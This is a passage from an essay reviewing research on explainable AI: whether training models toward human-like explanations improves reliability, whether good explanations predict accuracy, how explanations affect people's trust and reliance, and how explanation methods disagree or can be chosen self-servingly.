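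- **Invariance:** its explanation should give unimportant regions a score of zero, much as in the method of Ross and colleagues.
- **Alignment:** its explanation should resemble the human one.

The first two objectives change the pictures the model trains on, while the last two act on its explanations, which the researchers computed as plain gradients.

They used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes and exact outlines of the relevant objects. GQA has real photographs, with the relevant objects worked out from the program that generated each question. For VQA-HAT, people had uncovered the parts of a blurred photograph that they needed to answer the question. To get out-of-distribution data, Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their opening words, then put 80% of each group on one side of the split and 20% on the other, choosing the side at random. The table gives the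 accuracy of a standard model called UpDn, in percent:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, similar data | CLEVR-XAI, new mix | GQA, similar data | GQA, new mix | VQA-HAT, similar data | VQA-HAT, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random regions | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
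| VisFIS with random annotations | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS came first in every column, but it did worse than ordinary training when given random annotations. Its largest gain over the best method without human annotations was 4.7 points, on the new mix of CLEVR-XAI questions. With LXMERT, a stronger model, VisFIS beat ordinary training on the same questions by only 1.1 points.

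This answers Shrestha and colleagues' criticism for VisFIS, though the last row is a rather weak comparison. Under the sufficiency objective, random annotations force the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, which could make it worse. Hiding random regions is a stronger comparison. On the new mix of CLEVR-XAI questions, VisFIS beat ordinary training by 7.0 points and hiding random regions beat it by 2.3, so about a third of the improvement there didn't require annotations.

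The gain also didn't come from more human-like explanations. On CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between model and human explanations was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after VisFIS. Training for alignment alone raised it to 0.37, but that model was about two points less accurate on the new mix than the VisFIS model.

### Newer tests of explanation-guided training

VisFIS combines training on edited pictures with training on explanations, so its success doesn't show which of the two was responsible. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the four objectives separately. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three spurious signals: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The signal matched the item of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in the test images.

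Training on the clothes alone, with the background removed, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. It helped most with patches and backgrounds that strongly predicted the answer, and less with the tint, because the tint also covers the clothes. The two objectives that act on explanations increased the clothes' share of the heatmaps' total importance by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the strength of each objective based on accuracy on images with random signals.

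More reliable models did not have more faithful explanations either. When backgrounds matched the clothes 95% of the time, training on the clothes alone improved accuracy but lowered the faithfulness scores of all six explanation methods the researchers tried. In the same experiments, some models that relied on the corner patch had very faithful explanations, because the heatmaps correctly highlighted the patch.

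Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. Training a network to produce a good heatmap can change the heatmap more than it changes the basis for the network's predictions. Their images are artificial. They think explanation targets based on real causes might work better than object outlines.

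Other recent papers report larger benefits. *ALIGN*, from *From Attribution to Action* (2025), learns which regions matter and trains the classifier's heatmaps to match them. After training on one collection of photographs, it scored 96.63% on another, compared with 91.92% for the best competing method. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also reports gains on new collections, but warns that noisy heatmaps can occasionally strengthen a spurious signal. Both papers credit the gains to better explanations. But Shrestha and colleagues' experiment suggests that the extra training could help for some other reason, so a rise in accuracy isn't enough to show that better explanations caused it.

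Developers can run a similar experiment on a language model without training it, by putting worked examples with explanations in the prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), replacing the explanations with ones from a different dataset consistently hurt performance, while swapping them within a dataset hurt on some tasks and made little difference on others. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) found that explanations improved a language model's predictions even with 10% noise, and improved them more as the noise fell. So the content of the explanations matters to some extent. But the model was given these explanations, so their benefit doesn't show that a model that explains itself well is reliable.

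### Does a good explanation mean the answer is right?

Ying and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They grouped 4 million answers from their CLEVR-XAI models by how faithful the explanation was, measured by how the model's confidence changed when they kept or removed the highlighted regions. Within each group, they checked whether answers with more plausible explanations were more often right.

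For the most faithful explanations, plausibility was strongly related to accuracy. The answer had about a 90% chance of being right when the explanation matched the human one as closely as possible, and about a 12.5% chance when it matched as little as possible. For the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

This makes sense because, if a question is about a red cube and a faithful heatmap shows that the model relied on a blue ball, the answer is probably wrong. An unfaithful heatmap may highlight the cube regardless of what the model relied on. Ying and colleagues note that the relationship may not be causal, since easy questions could produce both right answers and tidy explanations. The finding can still help someone decide whether to accept a single answer, but only if they can tell that the explanation is faithful, which most users can't.

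The link between plausible explanations and accurate answers also doesn't carry over to models. When Ying and colleagues compared models by their average plausibility and accuracy, the correlation was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that better explanations tended to accompany correct answers in four newer models that handle both text and images. The models classified pictures after seeing a few labelled examples, and another AI model graded their written explanations. The link was especially strong for grades on naming features that set the chosen class apart. However, the grader saw both the picture and the chosen class, so it could have given an explanation a lower grade because the answer was visibly wrong. The grades also didn't measure faithfulness.

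Asking the models for better explanations did not improve their accuracy, which was 93.8% when they gave only a label and 90.1% when they also had to justify it in formal logic.

### Do good explanations predict performance on new data?

A developer often can't test a model on the data it will eventually meet. Ying and colleagues asked whether "right reason" measures could fill the gap. They measured how well about 100 models met the sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance objectives on familiar data, then tried to predict the models' accuracy on the new mix of questions:

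| Information used for the prediction | Correlation with accuracy on the new mix |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency alone | 0.333 |
| Invariance alone | 0.157 |
| Uncertainty alone | 0.021 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and the three measures above | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| Ordinary accuracy and the model's average confidence | 0.907 |

Neither the "right reason" measures nor the quality of the explanations added anything to ordinary accuracy. Confidence added a little, except for LXMERT.

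Ordinary accuracy may have done so well because of the kind of new data used. Changing the mix of questions makes the task harder for every model, but the better models tend to stay ahead. A strong spurious signal can reverse the order. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, the more closely the signal matched the clothes, the better ordinary models did on similar images and the worse they did when the signal was random. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose badly in such cases, so explanations have the best chance of helping there.

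Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested that situation with chest X-rays. In their training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from one side (front or back), and in the test set the pattern was reversed. They trained networks in several ways, most of which used doctors' outlines of the diseased area. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. They also measured how much each network's gradient heatmaps overlapped with the outlines, where 1 is a perfect match:

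| Training | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Scrambling everything outside the outline | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff trains a network to have similar internal activations whether or not the area outside the outline is scrambled. Its network performed best on the new data, but had slightly less overlap than one trained the ordinary way. GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On simple artificial images, though, overlap and performance had risen together.

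Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of a failure may not be in any one part of the image. The angle of an X-ray affects the whole picture, including the lungs, so a heatmap centred on the lungs can't show whether the network is responding to the disease or to how the lungs look from that angle. The researchers used small datasets and extreme shifts, so they don't rule out a link between heatmaps and performance in other settings, but they doubt that heatmaps can diagnose poor performance on new data. One of their training methods, ActDiff, also lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the training and test sets had the same mix of views.

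More capable models don't reliably have better heatmaps either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, and in most comparisons the larger networks' heatmaps were no better. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the best networks had an AUC of 0.87, but only about 1% to 3% of the pixels that the heatmaps ranked highest fell inside the area doctors had marked. That area averaged 1.4% of the image, so the heatmaps were little better than random, although such a small target also makes the test harsh.

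*From XAI to Stories* (2026) suggests the opposite, since the explanations of its more accurate forecasting models received higher ratings. But it compared only three models, and the rankings by accuracy and by explanation quality would match by chance one time in six.

The best evidence for a link comes from the inner workings of networks. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted the circuit that a network uses to recognise each class of object and compared the circuits across different styles of picture. Their score is

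(average similarity of circuits for the same class) − (average similarity of circuits for different classes)

Suppose a network uses similar circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches, and the same is true of its other classes, with an average similarity of 0.8. If circuits for different classes have an average similarity of 0.3, the score is the difference, 0.5. A low score means that the network either recognises dogs differently in different styles or uses much the same circuit for dogs and horses.

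Across 48 networks, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88. A common measure that compares activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their score will rank networks correctly given enough styles. Their proof assumes that more reliable networks have higher scores, which they checked on three datasets but did not prove.

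This supports the idea that reliable networks use the same mechanism in different settings. The score doesn't measure whether anyone would understand an explanation of that mechanism or find it convincing. A developer could use the score to choose between models without reading an explanation.

### Some unreliable models have no good explanation

These researchers all asked whether explanations lead to reliability or at least reveal it. Druce and colleagues, from DARPA's programme, came across the reverse, where explanations depend on reliability. They trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person, and sometimes headed towards an enemy and turned away at the last moment.

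The team wanted counterfactual explanations, for example that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there. They could not get sensible ones. When they changed the situation, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of the explanation method.

They tried the game with fewer enemies or none, with part of the board already covered, and with the player in a different place. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and doesn't know what to do if the scene changes.

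Other training methods were less brittle. After training on 10,000 levels of the game CoinRun, agents trained with DQN, the method used for Amidar, could handle 80% of new levels, while agents trained with PPO could handle 90%. The team did not test whether the PPO agents were also easier to explain, so the evidence connecting explainability to reliability comes mainly from the Amidar case.

The connection is still plausible. A short explanation describes a pattern in what a model does, and a model that has only memorised its moves may have no such pattern. But a model can follow a consistent pattern and still be unreliable, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow. Developers who can't find a coherent explanation have a reason to test the model under changed conditions, as Druce and colleagues did. If they do find one, they still have to check whether the rule it describes is a good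 one.

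## Do better explanations help people rely on a model correctly?

Even a reliable loan model is sometimes wrong, so the loan officer has to decide for each application whether to follow it. DARPA assumed that good explanations would improve the officer's understanding of the model, which would lead to appropriate trust and better decisions. Researchers have since tested these steps, usually one at a time.

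Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, and often test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do. To measure appropriate reliance, they count how often people follow the model's correct advice and override its wrong advice.

An explanation can raise trust and still make decisions worse. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 applications and is right about 70 of them:

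| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 50 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| All advice followed | 59 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 71 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

With explanations, the officer follows the model more often and would probably report trusting it more, but the six extra correct decisions don't make up for the nine extra mistakes. A study that included only correct advice would have counted the explanations as a success. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its experiment has this limitation, since all the advice was correct.

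Jessica Hullman objects that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges decisions by how they turn out. A loan officer might correctly think the model is more likely to be right than they are, approve an application on its advice, and then see the borrower lose her job and default. Most researchers would call this overreliance, even though the decision was sensible. The problem is less serious when researchers give explanations to a random half of the officers, because bad luck should affect both halves about equally.

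### Explanations raise trust slightly

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section, and "weak" is more accurate.

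The studies' results also varied a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The spread they report implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting.

A stronger correlation wouldn't necessarily be better, because the analysis doesn't measure whether the models were trustworthy. People's answers to questionnaires also don't closely match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. AI suggestions influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation didn't increase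 that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

### Faithful explanations and understanding

Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations improve understanding. They asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would classify a wavy line as A or B. Each line was mostly random but contained one added peak (class A) or dip (class B), which took up 15% of its length. The random part had peaks and dips of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap showed where it was, and participants had to look there on the line to see whether it was a peak or a dip.

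One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the AI's rule correctly |
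|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors do little harm. That may just be because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

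Even among the 51 participants shown fully correct heatmaps, only 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many of the others did little better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could describe the rule. Another nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern. Some people in the study mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath.

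Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly little or not at all otherwise. So a satisfaction questionnaire may be least informative when the explanations are unfaithful.

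Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the bad ones misled people or were merely useless. Participants also had no wrong advice to catch, because the simulated AI was always right.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

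The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. For the next six patients, they also saw AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Of the clinicians, 226 were randomly assigned to see heatmaps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions without heatmaps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. These were the results:

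| Model | Heatmaps | Change from 73.0% (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have raised or lowered accuracy. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians well below their accuracy without AI.

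Jabbour told the medical news outlet The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious. The heatmaps highlighted only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. The outlet reports that the biased model mainly reduced specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. It also notes that the participants were younger than average and that an online survey differs from work on a ward.

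This agrees with the study of dog-breed networks, in which people often failed to reject a network even after seeing evidence of a spurious signal. A clinician who sees highlighted bones still has to work out that the model is responding to signs of old age and then decide what to do about its prediction.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model has no planted fault. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

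### Persuasive explanations

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised the share of right advice they followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The paper found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

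Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check the advice. They showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each condition:

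| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but reasoning text did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so even a ten-point difference between two conditions could be chance.

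Participants were more likely to accept an answer, but less likely to judge it correctly, when they found the full reasoning text helpful. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the text unhelpful.

### Placebo explanations

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one. A lender could give an empty reason by telling an applicant, "We refused your loan because our system assessed your application." Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested such placebo explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a program that recommended food and gave real explanations, placebo explanations or none. Trust was similar with placebo and real explanations, although a study could easily miss a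 difference with groups this small.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews later studies, including one in which people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when given placebo explanations than when given none. It also describes an experiment in which online workers learned to solve chess puzzles with an AI assistant's help. They did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebo ones. So an explanation's content can affect performance, even if an empty explanation is enough to raise trust.

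*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with language models as the readers. Well-written explanations of electricity forecasts did not improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the readers' stated confidence. A control with placebo text indicated that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The explanations also seemed to make the readers worse at flagging unreliable forecasts for out-of-distribution data. People may react differently, so this is only weak evidence about human users.

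But people don't accept every explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with bogus explanations than with none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

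These results would make sense if people mainly respond to how plausible an explanation seems. An empty explanation that looks normal can then raise trust, while an odd one can lower it, even if it accurately describes a good model. For example, the doctor rejects the more accurate model because its use of a suppressor variable looks odd.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation can help the loan officer catch mistakes if it makes the advice quicker to check. Suppose the explanation for the model's refusal is that the applicant owes £120,000. The officer can look at her form, see that she owes £12,000, and override the refusal. A feature score of −0.4 for debt would be much harder to check, because the officer doesn't know what the score should be.

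*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. It also cites evidence that highlighting the relevant words in a question reduces mental effort and helps people judge the answer. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

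In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims and asked them to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. Two documents that the system had used were one click away. Most participants named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation.

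But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, although they went back to them if the explanation seemed flawed. A fluent explanation can therefore make people check less, even though it is supposed to help them check. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering task in which answers with sources were associated with less overreliance, yet people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The presence or reputation of the sources may have influenced people more than the content did.

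Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that required people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. This reduced overreliance, but people disliked it.

Their own experiment, with 628 people, tried a less demanding method. An AI recommended physical exercises, and a second model predicted what a typical person would choose. The explanation covered only the differences between the AI's choice and the predicted one. People who saw these explanations became better at making such decisions by themselves than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Buçinca and colleagues argue that skilled people are better at recognising and overriding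 an AI's mistakes, but they studied only short-term learning.

### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation makes checking easier depends partly on what the user already knows. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. When a wrong suggestion differed from their first choice and came with a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to it in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written explanations did, in 59.0% of cases, so experience did not protect people from every kind of explanation.

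How much an explanation helps also depends on how well people know the task. When participants in the exam experiment said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation, slightly better than with any of the explanations. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged it correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 56.7% with arguments for and against. These groups were small, but explanations plausibly add little for someone who can already check the answer.

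The model's accuracy also affects the results, even if explanations don't help people spot mistakes. In the loan example, explanations reduced the number of correct decisions from 71 to 68. If the model were right 90 times out of 100 and the officer responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the number from about 71 to 76. The officer would be no better at recognising wrong advice, but would receive less of it. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make explanations look helpful when they only make people more likely to follow the model's advice.

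A lender could test its explanations on past applications with known outcomes, as long as it includes enough that the model got wrong. It should give some officers placebo explanations instead, and report decisions on right and wrong advice separately. If real explanations help officers override wrong advice more often than placebo ones do, without making them reject more right advice, the improvement probably comes from the content of the explanations.

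## Is there one right explanation, and can the choice be manipulated?

An explanation's content depends on the model and the explanation method as well as on the decision. Two models can give every applicant the same score and still have different explanations, even if both explanations are faithful.

Suppose the lender has a northern and a southern branch, and every past applicant applied at the branch in their home district. The branch and district columns in its records therefore always match. Model A reads only the branch, and model B reads only the district. Both give northern applicants 0.60 and southern applicants 0.90. Half the applicants come from each district, so the average score is 0.75 and a northern applicant is 0.15 below it. The two versions of SHAP divide up that 0.15 as follows:

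| Model and version of SHAP | Branch | District |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, filling in a missing feature from all applicants | −0.15 | 0 |
| Model B, filling it in from all applicants | 0 | −0.15 |
| Either model, filling it in from similar applicants | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The first two rows are both correct, each for its own model, but they lead to different advice. A northern applicant could get 0.90 from model A by applying at the southern branch, but model B would still give her 0.60. The third row is the same for both models because this version considers only combinations that occur in the data, where the models never differ. Past applications therefore can't show which model the lender uses, and they give the lender no reason to prefer either. But if the districts differ in their ethnic mix, the lender might prefer model A because citing the branch in a refusal letter looks better than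 citing the district.

### Methods that disagree about one model

Explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of even a single model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of them had run into such conflicts in their everyday work.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of one network's prediction that a person has diabetes. Plain gradients ranked a measure of family history as the most important factor. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and treated the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and Integrated Gradients treated body mass index as evidence for it.

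Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. But a doctor who sees only one of the four explanations can't tell that another method would have given body mass index the opposite sign.

### Models that agree on the answer but not the reasons

In real data, features rarely match as perfectly as the branch and the district. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often models that agree on an answer have different explanations. The experiment used 24 datasets and five models for each, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression. For cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by their SHAP values in each model and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was below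 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons.

One of the datasets covers defendants scored by COMPAS. For defendants both models rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one model's explanation and age in the other's.

Thackshanaramana concludes that disagreement comes mainly from the type of model. Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. The type of model probably does matter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks:

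- Two models can both answer "yes" when one puts the probability at 51% and the other at 99%, and such different scores may well need different explanations.
- The experiment used one SHAP program for the tree-based models and another for logistic regression. When LIME explained all the models, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.
- In what the paper calls its central result, two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical explanations. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two were probably the same model.
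- Pairs of neural networks fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, although both networks were of the same type.

The paper also proposes a score for how far a set of models agrees about one case x:

R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ ρᵢⱼ

Here k is the number of models, ρᵢⱼ is the rank correlation between the explanations of models i and j, and the sum covers every pair. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is their average, 0.5.

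To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same datasets as the test, so they may work less well on other data. A lender that has trained only one model can't compute the score.

A low score suggests that an explanation may not hold if the model changes, but the explanation can still be correct. Models A and B rank the branch and the district in opposite orders, so their score is −1, the lowest possible, although both explanations are correct. A change of model matters to an applicant who plans to spend two years paying off her debt, since the lender may have a new model by then. For *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues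 (2022) generated counterfactuals for a typical person in a German credit dataset. Fewer than half of those that worked for a tree-based model also worked for logistic regression.

### Stable explanations

An explanation can also change when the model stays the same and the input barely moves. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, want explanations to stay nearly the same under four kinds of small change:

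- a little noise in the input
- a duplicate feature, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit
- a minor update to the model
- a mild shift in the data, including gradual change over time

Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) turns the size of the change into a score:

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

where Δ(x) is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after the small changes. Take the loan applicant whose SHAP values were 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. If adding £50 to her income changes them to 0.28 and 0.21, the differences add up to 0.03 and the index is 0.97. If they jump to 0.10 and 0.40, the differences add up to 0.40 and the index is 0.71. The result depends on the units. If the lender's scores ran from 0 to 100, the first change would count as 3 and the index would fall to 0.25, so comparisons make sense only on a common scale.

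Despite its name, the index measures only stability. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets a perfect score even though it is uninformative. In one of their tests, such an explanation scored 1 for stability over time, but the features it highlighted had no predictive value. Gradient-based explanations scored only 0.21, yet a simple model using their highlighted features accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome.

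Oddly, their results also show random explanations changing less over time than those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients on all three datasets in the main comparison. One reported distance is negative, which their definition doesn't allow. The index may still help developers notice that an explanation changes erratically, but a high value is no reason to believe the explanation.

Faithful explanations should sometimes differ between similar applicants. If the model treats any debt above £12,000 much more harshly, applicants who owe £11,990 and £12,010 should get different explanations.

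### Trusting what the methods agree on

Scientists often trust a result more if several independent methods produce it. Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, citing the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If SHAP, LIME and a saliency map all point to the same feature, the result is less likely to be a side effect of one method. The methods must have the same goal, since comparing an explanation of one decision with an explanation of the whole model would be pointless. They should also give different explanations for decisions that differ.

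But the methods may all agree and still be wrong. In the experiment with cats and dogs, five attribution methods all highlighted the watermark, even for networks trained without watermarks. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to altered copies of the input, so they can easily share a mistake.

Schuster and Boge therefore add a requirement: a method's agreement with others counts only if the method gives similar explanations for similar cases and models, and different explanations for different ones. The second condition excludes constant explanations, which score well on the ERI, and would also have revealed the watermark problem.

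This is a sensible filter, but Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They present no experiments, and say that researchers still need to find out how often explanations that meet both requirements are right. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Agreement produced this way is weaker evidence than agreement that arises without such training.

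### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model have a reason to pick the most revealing explanation. A lender that has refused a customer knows she may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to pick one that gives her few grounds to do so. Most legal duties to explain apply in adversarial settings.

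Repeated contact can keep people honest, because a colleague who keeps giving bad explanations loses trust, but the applicant will probably ask the lender only once.

The lender can choose from many explanations. In the German credit dataset, which has 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every individual. The lender also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the group of people SHAP compares the applicant with. In a small artificial example, changing that group shifted almost all the importance from one feature to another.

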